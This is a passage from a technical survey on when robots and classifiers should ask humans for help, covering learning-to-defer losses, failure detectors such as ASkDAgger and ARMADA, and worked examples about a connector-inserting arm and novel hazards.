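A factory that cares more about missed failures than interruptions could set its threshold to catch a chosen share of failures. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *ASKDAGGER*. When their robot asks for help, it shows the person its plan, such as where it will pick up and place an object. The person approves or corrects the plan, so every request also provides a label showing whether the robot would have been right.

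Nobody labels the plans the robot carries out without asking, so most labels come from cases where the robot was uncertain. A threshold based on those labels alone would seem to catch more failures than it does. To deal with this, ASkDAgger makes the robot sometimes ask at random, whatever its uncertainty. It also fits a curve relating uncertainty to failure and uses it to fill in likely labels for the cases where the robot did not ask.

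If the threshold catches a share *s* of failures and the robot also asks at random with probability *p*, the total share caught is

$$s + p(1 - s)$$

To catch 90% of failures with random requests 10% of the time, the threshold itself needs to catch about 89%.

Luijkx and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where a model asked for the correct label when it was uncertain. With a target of catching 90% of its mistakes, the model caught 89.9% over all of training, compared with only 62.8% without the filled-in labels. Meeting the target meant also asking about roughly 45% of the images it had classified correctly.

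The method also stayed close to a 90% target in simulated tasks where a robot arm picked up and placed objects, and on a real arm inserting coloured bolts into a model engine. In the engine task, people took an average of 3.7 seconds to approve a plan and 7 seconds to provide a correct one. A false alarm therefore takes little time to answer if the person is already at the screen, but would take more if it interrupted other work.

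A robot can also reduce the person's effort by asking an easier question. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, the robot first asks the person to clarify the instruction and requests physical help only when none of its possible actions would do the task. On a task with a cup, people intervened in 6% of steps, fewer than with HG-DAgger or EnsembleDAgger, even counting each question without physical help as a step of intervention.

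ASkDAgger's target applies to the kinds of failure in its recent data. If the robot is confident when it meets a cracked housing, the curve will predict success and the threshold will not trigger a request. Only the random requests could expose the problem. Suppose one housing in 1,000 is cracked and the robot asks at random before one insertion in ten. On average, it would make 10,000 insertions and 1,000 random requests before asking about one cracked housing. At a minute each, those requests would take nearly 17 hours, and the operator would still have to notice the crack.

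Luijkx and colleagues also found that their robot did better than robots trained with SafeDAgger or ThriftyDAgger when told to handle unfamiliar objects. This comparison tested the policy rather than the asking rule. The unfamiliar objects had sometimes been in view during training, and when the robot picked one up by mistake, the teacher could relabel the mistake as a correct demonstration for that object. The approach also works only if a person can judge a plan before the robot carries it out, so it suits choosing where to place a bolt better than controlling the force on a connector many times a second.

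### Adjusting the threshold after mistakes

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several robots work at once and queue their requests for the next free operator. Its failure detector, FLOAT, compares the whole run so far with each human demonstration using optimal transport, a method that matches the moments of one run to those of another so that the total difference is as small as possible. The score is the total difference from the closest demonstration, so it rises when the robot strays from all of them.

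The threshold starts at a high percentile of the scores from successful runs. It is meant to fall after a missed failure and rise after a false alarm, but the rule as printed would do the opposite, probably because of a sign error. These adjustments help only with failures that somebody notices. If a housing cracks internally and passes inspection, the system would count the run as a success and could use its score to set the next threshold.

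Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% over four real tasks, weighting failed and successful runs equally. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 95% for pouring marbles but only 80% for hanging a mug on a holder. They kept the robot's starting position and the scene layout the same within each stage of testing, which makes unusual scores easier to spot than in ordinary work.

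Over three rounds of work and two of retraining, the share of time under human control fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA started with more human control, so it had more room to improve. It also lets the robot return to an earlier point in the task while a person restores the scene, for example by picking up a fallen mug, and policies improved much less without this feature. The fall in human control therefore shows that the whole system taught the robots well, but not how much the asking rule contributed.

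FLOAT sometimes warned of a failure well after it had begun, and it raised a false alarm when a robot took unusually long to grasp a mug but succeeded. Late warnings may be a wider problem, as *TimelyDAgger* (2026) notes that earlier methods focus on whether the robot needs help and rarely address when the expert should take over.

To test ARMADA on an unseen scene, Yu and colleagues had three robots fold towels amid different distractions. They retrained the policy on the results and tested it in a fourth setting, new to all three robots. The policy's success rate there rose steadily over three rounds of deployment and retraining. They measured how well the policy folded towels, but not whether FLOAT asked for help when the folding was about to go wrong. They acknowledge that FLOAT does not naturally extend to new tasks, because it needs demonstrations of the task for comparison.

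## Learning to defer, the method from classification

With ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and ARMADA, the robot asks for help when its situation looks unusual or risky. None of these methods estimates how well the person would do in the robot's place. Learning to defer compares how well the machine and the person would each do. It comes from classification, where a computer sorts cases into categories, such as X-rays with and without pneumonia, and can pass some cases to a human expert.

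### From Chow's rule to the deferral loss

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the idea to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on classifiers that may refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a refusal carries a fixed penalty *c*, and the classifier's best answer is right with probability *p*. The average penalty for answering is then 1 − *p*. By Chow's rule, the classifier should answer only if this is no greater than *c*, or equivalently if *p* is at least 1 − *c*. If the penalty for refusing is 0.2, the classifier must be at least 80% sure to answer.

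When a refused case goes to a person, its cost depends on whether that person gets it right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore charge the system for the expert's mistakes too. For a case *x* with correct answer *y*, the *deferral loss* is

$$L = \big(1 - r(x)\big)\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y] + r(x)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[m \neq y] + c\big)$$

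where *h*(*x*) is the model's answer, *m* is the expert's answer, *c* is now the fee for consulting the expert, and *r*(*x*) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. Each indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The best rule follows from comparing the average costs of the two options. Answering costs 1 − *p*<sub>model</sub> and deferring costs 1 − *p*<sub>expert</sub> + *c*, where the *p*'s are the chances of being right on cases like this one. The system should therefore defer when

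$$p_{\text{expert}} - c > p_{\text{model}}$$

Suppose a camera on the assembly line sorts connectors into straight and bent. For one connector, the model would be right with probability 0.70, an inspector would be right with probability 0.85, and the fee for asking the inspector is 0.10. Since 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 is more than 0.70, the system should defer, which lowers the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.25. For another connector, the model's probability is also 0.70, but glare lowers the inspector's to 0.75. Deferring would raise the expected loss to 0.35, so the model should answer. Chow's rule would treat both connectors the same way because it depends only on the model's confidence.

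This is the same comparison as the one for the connector arm. It gives the same 1.5% threshold when the fee is 1/200 (a one-minute interruption against a 200-minute loss).

A model's confidence is sometimes enough to decide when it should defer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied systems in which one model can pass a case to another that uses more compute. They showed that a threshold on the first model's confidence works as well as the best rule if the second model is equally reliable on every case. The threshold can fail if the second model is a specialist, if some cases are so noisy that neither model can do better than chance, or if distribution shift makes the first model's confidence misleading. A threshold on a robot's doubt or risk can likewise fail when the operator is much better at some problems than others.

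They also showed that, under mild conditions, limiting the share of cases deferred is equivalent to setting some fee for deferral. The framework can therefore accommodate a budget of requests, which it would spend on the cases where help adds most. ThriftyDAgger instead spends its budget on the most novel and riskiest states, whether or not the operator could help.

### Training the model and the deferral rule together

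The deferral loss jumps between fixed values, so a computer cannot reduce it by small adjustments to a neural network. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is a smooth substitute, or *surrogate loss*, that treats "defer" as one more category. The network produces a score *g<sub>k</sub>* for each possible answer and a score *g*<sub>⊥</sub> for deferring. The computer turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

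$$s_k = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

Here the sum includes the score for deferring. The loss for one case is

$$L_{CE} = -\log s_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log s_\perp$$

The first term rewards giving a large share to the correct answer. The second applies only when the expert was right, and rewards giving a large share to deferring. The two terms compete because the shares add up to 1. In use, the system picks the option with the largest share.

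With enough data and a flexible enough network, each answer's share becomes proportional to its chance of being correct, and the share for deferring becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being correct. For the first connector, ignoring the fee, the shares are 0.70/1.85 = 0.38 for the model's best answer and 0.85/1.85 = 0.46 for deferring, so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general version that can include a fee.

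A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the best rule for the original loss, given unlimited data and a free choice of functions. Their loss is consistent, but so is a simpler method that trains the model by itself, estimates the expert's accuracy separately and compares it with the model's. They argue for joint training because real models have limited capacity. Suppose the expert is perfect on one group of cases, and the model can draw only a straight boundary between categories. A model trained alone may do badly on both groups because it tries to fit them with the same boundary. Training it together with the deferral rule allows the
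boundary to fit the group that the expert finds hard, while the expert handles the rest.

Consistency does not guarantee that training will find such a division of labour. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple dataset on which a straight-line classifier and a straight-line deferral rule together make no mistakes. The earlier methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's, all failed to find a good pair. They lack *realizable consistency*, which requires that if the chosen family of models contains a pair that makes no mistakes, minimising the loss over that family finds one.

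Mozannar and colleagues devised a new loss with this property. They also proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a pair that errs on noticeably fewer than half of cases, even when a perfect straight-line pair exists. The two results are compatible because a loss can have the right minimum and still be very hard to minimise.

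Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable consistency to systems with several experts, each with its own "defer" category. Their work covers both joint training and two-stage training, where developers train the predictor first, freeze it and then train only the rule for who handles each case. Earlier two-stage losses had realizable consistency only when the penalty for deferring to each expert was constant, which excludes penalties that depend on the expert's mistakes. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proposes estimating each expert's usefulness separately from the class prediction, which can also work with a frozen predictor. Two-stage training would suit most robots better, since retraining a large policy every time the asking rule changes would take a lot of computation.

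These methods learn from a fixed dataset. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the system learn as it works, with experts whose availability and reliability may change. After each case, the system finds out only whether the option it chose was right, so it must sometimes choose at random to learn how well the other options work.

Under certain technical assumptions, the system's total excess loss compared with the best fixed rule grows no faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup> over *T* cases. The bound on the average excess per case therefore falls tenfold when the number of cases rises a thousandfold. But the random choices are a problem for a robot, because continuing at random when the rule says to ask could snap a pin. ASkDAgger's random requests take up only the operator's time.

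### When "defer" labels hide the best rule

The simpler method of labeling each past case "defer" or "do not defer" and training an ordinary classifier on the labels can fail even with unlimited data, because the same labels can come from situations where the best rules for deferring are opposite. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) proved this in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*.

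In their first example, a case gets the label "defer" only if the expert would be right and the model wrong. The table applies their proportions to 300 cases on each of two production lines. The computer cannot tell the cases on a line apart, and consulting the expert is free.

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Both would be right | 200 | 0 |
| Only the expert would be right | 100 | 100 |
| Only the model would be right | 0 | 200 |
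| Cases labelled "defer" | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes if the expert takes every case | 0 | 200 |
| Mistakes if the model takes every case | 100 | 100 |

The labels are the same on both lines, but the system should always defer on line A and never on line B. Changing the label for cases where both are right or both are wrong doesn't solve the problem, because each way of labelling them has its own pair of examples. (The paper gives the cost of using the wrong rule as two thirds of cases on both lines. By its own proportions, the cost on line A is one third, but the best rules are still opposite.)

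The labels fail because they combine two facts, whether the expert was right and whether the model was right, into one. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead train one of their deferral rules on the difference between the two. A case scores +1 if only the second decision-maker (here, the expert) was right, −1 if only the first (the model) was right, and 0 otherwise. The system should defer when the average score is positive, so it should defer on line A, where the average is +1/3, but not on line B, where it is −1/3. If deferring carries a fee, the average must be greater than the fee.

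A record of takeovers without outcomes has the same weakness as the "defer" labels. If operators took over in a third of insertions of some kind, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the arm should always or never ask for help in such cases. Takeovers are also worse labels than those in the proof, which came from knowing exactly who would have been right.

The problem is smaller when help almost always works. If the expert is never wrong, line B cannot occur, and the share of cases labelled "defer" is the model's error rate. An operator who succeeds in 99% of insertions comes close to this, so accurate "help needed" labels might be good enough for ordinary jams, but they would be a poor guide to problems the operator often cannot fix. In either case, the labels have to mark real failures of the arm, not just takeovers.

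### What does not carry over to robots

Standard training for deferral needs both the correct answer and the expert's answer for every case. This is expensive but possible for images, because many people can label the same picture. One public set of 10,000 small photographs has about 51 human labels per photograph. But a robot arm and an operator cannot both make the first attempt at inserting a connector into the same housing, so each insertion shows only how one of them did.

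The standard theory also assumes that cases are independent. At ten frames a second, 100 insertions of 12 seconds each produce 12,000 frames, but if operators took over in only five of the runs, the record contains about five separate examples of trouble. Treating the frames as independent would make the rule look far better supported than it is. Putting frames from one run in both the training and test data would also make the test much too easy.

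Work on deferral in classification also usually assumes that deferring is instant and carries a penalty that does not depend on how busy the expert is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) drops this assumption for language models that can pass questions to a limited number of experts. The penalty then depends on the state of the system, and feedback from experts arrives late and only for the questions they received. For a robot, waiting can also make the expert less useful. Suppose the connector arm's operator has a 0.85 chance of success, the arm alone has a 0.70 chance, and asking carries a penalty of 0.10. If the operator is busy and the connector slips further while the arm waits, the operator's chance might fall to 0.75. Asking would then be worth only 0.65, and the arm would do better to continue alone.

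The last assumption is that one decision does not affect the next. This holds for a classifier reading different patients' X-rays, but every push by the arm moves the connector, so mistakes can build up as they do with cloned policies.

### Asking now or at the next step

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) describes a version for treatments that unfold over time. A model predicts how the patient's state will change, and at each step the system compares deferring now with waiting until the next step. The value of waiting includes the option of deferring later. In simplified form, the system should defer when

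$$V_{\text{defer}}(s_t) > \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

where *V*<sub>defer</sub> is the value of handing over in state *s<sub>t</sub>*, and *V*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) is the value of the next state if the system then makes the best choice.

Suppose asking now is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 to the connector arm. If it pushes instead, it succeeds with probability 0.70 and jams otherwise. If the operator can clear a jam 60% of the time, asking after a jam is worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Pushing first is worth 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85, so the arm should push. But if a jam always snaps a pin, pushing is worth only 0.70, and the arm should ask first. Pushing first is better as long as a jammed connector is worth more than about 0.17. The rule for single cases ignores this value, so it is sure to be right only when there is no second chance.

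The medical system learned to defer before trouble developed, and it achieved a better balance between long-term outcomes and the number of deferrals on synthetic, semi-synthetic and real data. It also adapted when the dynamics changed over time. But the comparison depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions. A model trained on undamaged housings would predict that a cracked one will hold, so the arm would push without asking for help.

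### Learning from logged human decisions

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, address the problem of missing outcomes. Their method learns from a log of situations, the actions people chose and the rewards that followed, with no record of what other actions would have achieved. It trains a policy π, which chooses actions, and a router *d*, which gives the probability of sending a case to a person. Together they maximise

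$$\sum_i \left[ d(x_i)\,(r_i - C) + \big(1 - d(x_i)\big)\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i \right]$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the logged reward, *C* is the fee for using a person and π̂<sub>0</sub> is an estimate of how often people chose the logged action in such situations. Dividing by π̂<sub>0</sub> makes up for actions that people rarely chose. Suppose operators reduced the insertion force in a quarter of similar cases. To judge a policy that always reduces it, the method uses only that quarter and counts each case four times.

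This works only if, in every kind of situation, people sometimes chose each action. If operators always take over when a pin starts to bend, the log contains no examples of what happens when the arm continues. The method also assumes that the log includes everything that influenced both the decision and the result. This assumption fails if an operator takes over because of a creak that no sensor recorded.

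Gao and colleagues suggest assuming that people chose correctly in situations where they always made the same choice. They found some support for this in social media posts that people had checked for hate speech. On the 463 posts where people's decisions were most predictable, the average reward was 0.478 out of a possible 0.5. But the assumption would be dangerous for novel hazards. If operators never take over during an insertion that looks normal, the method would treat pushing as right even when the housing is cracked.

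In a test with real human decisions about scientific texts and a fee of 0.1, the policy and people together earned a total reward of about 240, compared with 231 for a policy alone and 220 for people alone. Training the policy first and the router afterwards did no better than the policy alone.

The router is a learned model, so it can be wrong about unfamiliar cases. Gao and colleagues therefore put a separate novelty test in front of it, which learns what the training data looks like and sends anything too different straight to a person. This relies on people handling unfamiliar cases better than the model does.

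The researchers tested this by training the system on handwritten digits and then switching to photographs of house numbers. With a fee of 0.05, the system without the novelty test earned 46% of the reward that people earned working alone. With the test, it earned the same amount as people because it sent them every image. The researchers simulated the people in this experiment and assumed that these simulated people would do equally well on both kinds of image. In a similar test with the scientific texts and real human decisions, the system again matched people by sending them every case.

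In the reversed version of the digit experiment, the novelty test made almost no difference. In a synthetic experiment, it made no clear difference when the shift was small but raised the total reward by about 12% when the shift was largest.

These results show that a novelty test can prevent a collapse when nearly everything changes. Handing all the work back to people is a sensible response to such a change. But a factory also needs to catch rare hazards, such as one hand in the fixture among thousands of ordinary insertions, and these experiments did not test that. The researchers also tuned the novelty test on a small sample of data from after the shift, including the rewards, so tuning it the same way for a novel hazard would require a sample that already contains the hazard.

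Charusaie and Samadi show how to build a similar safeguard into the deferral rule by limiting how often the model may answer unfamiliar cases. The resulting rule leans towards deferring when a case is more typical of the unfamiliar data than of the training data. Developers have to specify what the unfamiliar data looks like, which they can do for a hazard such as a hand in the fixture only if someone has thought of it in advance.

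## Predicting whether help will improve the outcome

Like a system that learns to defer, a robot in trouble needs to predict what a person's help would achieve. Otherwise it can waste time asking someone who is inexperienced, busy or unable to fix the problem.

### When help achieves little

Even experts' help varies in value. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports 12 half-hour search missions with small teams of robots and two very experienced operators. The teams found 90 of 96 hidden objects when the operators could direct the robots, and 81 when the robots explored alone and the operators only confirmed their finds. In one mission, robots exploring alone got stuck at a narrow gap, but an operator got them past it in the matching run. In another, the robots exploring alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner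 than the team an operator could direct.

Novices can be confident even when their help is poor. In Jiang and colleagues' study of 27 people supervising a robot in tunnels, novices often chose directions that led to detours. Yet they rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and well above intermediate ones (4.2). They also had the strongest preference for the robot to ask for help, although their help was the least useful.

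Busy people may not help at all. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 140 people did timed jobs in a virtual office while a robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Participants led it to the right room 29% of the time and ignored it 45% of the time. They helped less when they were busy, and frequent requests made busy people even less likely to help. An operator whose job is to answer requests would presumably do much better.

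But even dedicated staff can fall behind when many robots ask for help at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power cut in San Francisco disabled so many traffic lights that requests from Waymo's cars for people to confirm their decisions spiked. The backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. A new hazard could cause a similar backlog in a factory. For example, a batch of cracked housings might reach every robot arm on the same morning.

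### Measuring the benefit of help

*Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* (2023) defines the value of help as the expected reduction in cost. The paper applies this measure to moving a robot to a better position and to telling it where it is. It also suggests using the measure to choose which robot to help when only one can receive help.

*REALM* describes a way to choose between kinds of help. The computer samples many possible movements from the robot's policy and estimates how much they would still vary after each kind of help. If the samples follow two clear paths, asking the person to pick one removes most of the variation, but if they spread in every direction, the person may need to take control. The method favours options that require less input from the person.

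This method measures uncertainty rather than success, and it assumes that the person generally knows what to do. It uses the same estimate of the uncertainty left after a person takes control in every situation. It could therefore rate human control highly when the arm's possible movements vary widely, even if the socket is too narrow for anyone to fit the connector.

### Learning from progress with and without help

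Building on the earlier tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues instead used recorded outcomes to train a rule for when the robot should ask for help. For data, they divided 134 simulated exploration runs into more than 99,000 sequences of 100 time steps. To vary the help in these runs, they trained models of novice and expert helpers on the 27 participants' interventions.

The rule takes in the robot's recent movement and progress, a map of nearby obstacles and the time since its last request. A shared network turns this history into a compact summary, from which the computer makes three kinds of estimate:

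- The first predictor estimates how much progress the robot will make alone. It learns from stretches of autonomous exploration, leaving out periods when the robot was following a person's directions.
- The second estimates how much progress will follow an intervention.
- The last part estimates the long-term value of asking and of continuing, and the robot takes the option with the higher value.

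The two progress predictors do not make the decision themselves. Training them improves the shared summary, which the value estimates then use. Those values come from offline reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground | +1 |
| The robot explores no new ground | −1 |
| The robot asks, a person intervenes and the explored area grows by Δ | 1 + 10 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ</sup>) |
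| The robot asks and a person intervenes, but no progress follows | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody intervenes and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody intervenes and it stays stuck | +1 |

If Δ is in square metres, a request followed by 1 square metre of progress earns 8.3, one followed by 5 earns 10.9, and no request can earn more than 11. The formula therefore separates useful help from useless help but gives good and excellent help nearly the same value. It also has no term for the operator's time when a request succeeds, so a factory could not simply enter the price of an interruption.

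A more serious problem is that the reward compares the explored area before and after the intervention, so the request gets credit even if the robot was about to free itself. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues picked 40 robot states at random and replayed each in simulation, once with an intervention and once without. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

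In separate simulated runs, the robot explored 15 square metres in the ten seconds after asking expert-like helpers for help, and 12 after asking novice-like ones. If the replays covered a similar length of time, the robot would have made between a third and a half of that progress without help. The replay result is also a single average. A stronger test of the rule would compare the benefit of help between states where the robot would ask and states where it would not.

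The rule also did better than simpler ones in simulation. With novice-like helpers, the robot explored 217 square metres using this rule. It explored 190 if it instead asked for help whenever it had stopped moving or exploring for several seconds, and 205 if it asked whenever its predicted progress was low without help but high enough with it.

### The study with a walking robot

Jiang and colleagues then had 20 people supervise Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor course. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one session the robot never asked for help, and in each of the other two it used a different rule for deciding when to ask. During every session, the person also had to check whether the robot had correctly identified objects in its camera images.

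| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of requests that led to an intervention and progress | None | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Compared with the session without requests, the learned rule added about 10 square metres per request and the fixed rule less than 2. With the learned rule, the average number of fruitless requests per session fell from about nine to four, while the number of successful ones fell only from eight to seven. Participants' trust in the robot and their ratings of the requests' usefulness did not differ clearly between the rules.

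The results are encouraging for a rule trained entirely in simulation. But most participants were novices, so the study is weak evidence of how well the rule works with experienced operators. The simulated helpers responded immediately, whereas real people may delay or ignore a request. The outdoor test compared the rule with only one other asking rule, the fixed one.

The study also doesn't show how the learned rule handles new kinds of hazard, because the outdoor course had the same general kinds of trouble as the simulation, such as narrow passages, obstacles and repeated movement back and forth. The logs were not detailed enough to compare requests and recoveries for different kinds of failure. The reward counts only explored ground, so a robot walking steadily towards a drop would receive +1 at every step until it fell.

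### Weighing a request against the person's workload

Whether a request is worthwhile also depends on how much effort it takes to answer. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that picks up bites of food with a fork for people who cannot feed themselves. The robot can either choose among six ways of angling the fork or ask the person which to use.

The researchers first measured how demanding people found different questions from a robot. In an online study, 14 people with limited mobility, three occupational therapists simulating such limits and 89 other people answered the robot's questions, sometimes while doing another task. The researchers used the participants' ratings to fit a model that predicts a person's workload from the questions already asked.

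Suppose *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the estimated chances of success for the best and second-best ways of picking up the food, and *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are the margins of uncertainty. The robot asks when

$$(r_2 + u_2) - (r_1 - u_1) > wW$$

where *W* is the predicted workload if it asks now and *w* sets how much workload counts. If the estimates are 0.6 ± 0.1 and 0.5 ± 0.2, the left side is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With *w* at 0.4 and a workload of 0.4, the right side is 0.16 and the robot asks. If earlier questions have raised the workload to 0.6, the right side is 0.24 and it chooses for itself.

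In a study with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, this rule achieved 26% higher success than a robot that never asked. The increase in workload was 47% smaller than with a robot that always asked. The robot usually asked about banana slices, which are soft and hard to pick up, and handled carrot and melon alone.

The simulations give weaker support for the rule. With the workload model based on people without mobility limits, the robot asked for help with 87% of food items and its average success rate was 67%, compared with 73% when it always asked and 29% when it never did. With the model based on people with limited mobility and the therapists, it asked for help with only 33% of items and its average success rate fell to 34%. On a combined score for success and workload, always asking did about as well as the rule in both cases.

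Banerjee and colleagues assume the person always names the best of the six actions. If the food is frozen to the plate, none of the six may work, and a person who could free it by hand cannot offer that help.

Requests are also less disruptive if the robot can safely wait for help, which a car at a dark traffic light cannot. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had 11 people track a moving target on one screen while supervising a simulated robot on another. Their fitted model suggests that people usually tracked slightly better when the robot asked for help than when it worked alone. They could finish the tracking first, knowing that the robot would not move.

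### When the helper's reliability changes

An operator who is good at clearing jams in the morning may be worse at it late in a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly identified 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. In the paper's method, the expert's chance of being right depends on the time as well as the case. Such changes affect when the system should defer only if they change whether the expert or the model is more reliable. If the expert tires but is always more reliable than the model, the system should defer throughout.

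They tested one version with a separate deferral score for each position in a sequence of cases, and another with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert's last checked answer was correct. The table compares the recurrent version with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time. AUROC measures how well the system's scores rank cases with a condition above those without it, where 1 is perfect.

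| Task and simulated expert | Ordinary deferral | Recurrent version |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, expert who deteriorates sharply | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, expert with a temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, expert who declines late | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general hospital pattern | 0.792 AUROC | 0.836 AUROC |
| Chest X-rays, emergency department pattern | 0.774 AUROC | 0.806 AUROC |
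| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up and then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

The simpler version did about as well on photographs and X-rays. All the experts were simulated, although for photographs their accuracy changed over a session as real people's had. When Mou and colleagues replayed those people's real answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest of the three gains could not be distinguished from chance. For the X-rays, they exaggerated how much the experts' reliability rose and fell to make the methods easier to compare.

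Most of the gain on photographs came from learning a pattern that repeated in testing. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. When the researchers added an unexpected 15-point drop in the expert's accuracy, the recurrent version's lead during the drop shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7 for one expert and from 0.9 to 0.2 for another. This suggests the method would cope better with an operator who tires every afternoon than with one whose performance drops unexpectedly, for example after bad news.

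If the system stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no more feedback and cannot detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

### Situations where nobody has tried helping

A rule that learns from past help has the same problem in situations where nobody has ever intervened. Jiang and colleagues use conservative Q-learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log. This helps prevent overestimating actions with little data, but it can also lower the estimated value of asking for help when the log contains few examples of it.

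Suppose we trained the connector arm this way. Operators had no reason to intervene while a housing looked normal, so in the log the arm almost always continues at those moments. Training would therefore lower the estimated value of asking whenever a housing looks normal, even if it has an invisible crack. A colleague's hand in the fixture would look different, but the arm would have to extrapolate the values of both asking and continuing. Whether it asked would depend on which logged situations the hand happened to resemble.

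The feeding robot's rule, by contrast, makes a request more likely when a food is unfamiliar, because having little experience with the food widens the margins *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>. Nanavati and colleagues' robot also asks people it has little data on, partly to learn how helpful they are. Both choices make sense when a wasted request takes only a few seconds.

They can also make sense when failure has serious consequences, provided the arm can detect that it is likely to fail. In the earlier example, where continuing would lose 60 minutes on average and an interruption takes one, asking saves time on average if the operator can prevent more than one in 60 of the failures. Because that threshold is so low, a lack of evidence that help works is a poor reason for the arm not to ask.

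## What a record can support about hazards it does not contain

Asking for help may cause very little disruption, but something still has to prompt the arm to ask. Whether a novel hazard does so depends on how it affects the arm's sensor readings and how the asking rule responds to them. The table shows four examples.

| Novel hazard | What the arm senses | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's hand is in the fixture | An unfamiliar image, and the policy is unsure what to do | Doubt or a novelty score |
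| The housing is missing | A force lower than any in the record, which the takeover predictor rates as very safe | A novelty score separate from the predictor |
| The housing has a hairline crack | The same readings as for a sound housing | Another sensor, an inspection or a warning from the supplier |
| After a repair, the fixture's green lamp means that the clamp is open | The same green lamp that used to mean the clamp was closed | Recent outcomes or corrections from people |

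### Why each hazard needs a different signal

The hand is the easiest hazard to detect, because either uncertainty or a novelty score could respond to it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that also need no examples of failure. They look for inconsistent behaviour by the policy and departures from normal progress, so they might respond if the hand made the arm hesitate.

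The missing housing shows how a predictor can be confidently wrong about something new. Suppose the record covers insertion forces from 8 to 20 newtons, with most takeovers at the high end. A logistic regression might learn that the log-odds of a takeover are *F* − 16, where *F* is the force in newtons. The predicted chance is then 50% at 16 newtons and 1.8% at 12. With no housing in place, the connector meets no resistance, so the force is 0 newtons and the predicted chance is about one in nine million. The arm would keep pushing until the pins hit the metal base of the fixture. A novelty score would flag the reading because it is 8 newtons below the lowest force in the record. Gao and colleagues run their novelty test before the router for a similar reason.

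No asking rule that uses only the arm's sensors can tell a cracked housing from a good one, because both give the same readings and so lead to the same answer. Asking at random would catch cracked housings only at the same rate as it interrupted good insertions. A better model or more training data would not change this.

The arm might be right to continue, given what it can sense. If one housing in 1,000 is cracked and 30% of those split, the cracks add only 0.03 percentage points to the chance of failure for a normal-looking housing. But if a new supplier's whole batch is cracked, the chance of a split is 30%, and the images look the same. Telling the two cases apart requires other information, such as an ultrasonic test or the batch number. A force sensor might also reveal the crack once the arm starts pushing, though perhaps too late to save the housing.

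The green lamp doesn't look new either, so a novelty score would stay low. But every green lamp now has the new meaning, so after a few failed insertions the arm could learn to ask whenever the lamp is green. Outcomes would eventually show that a batch of housings was bad too, but the arm could respond only by asking about every housing that looks normal.

### Opposite rules that fit the same record

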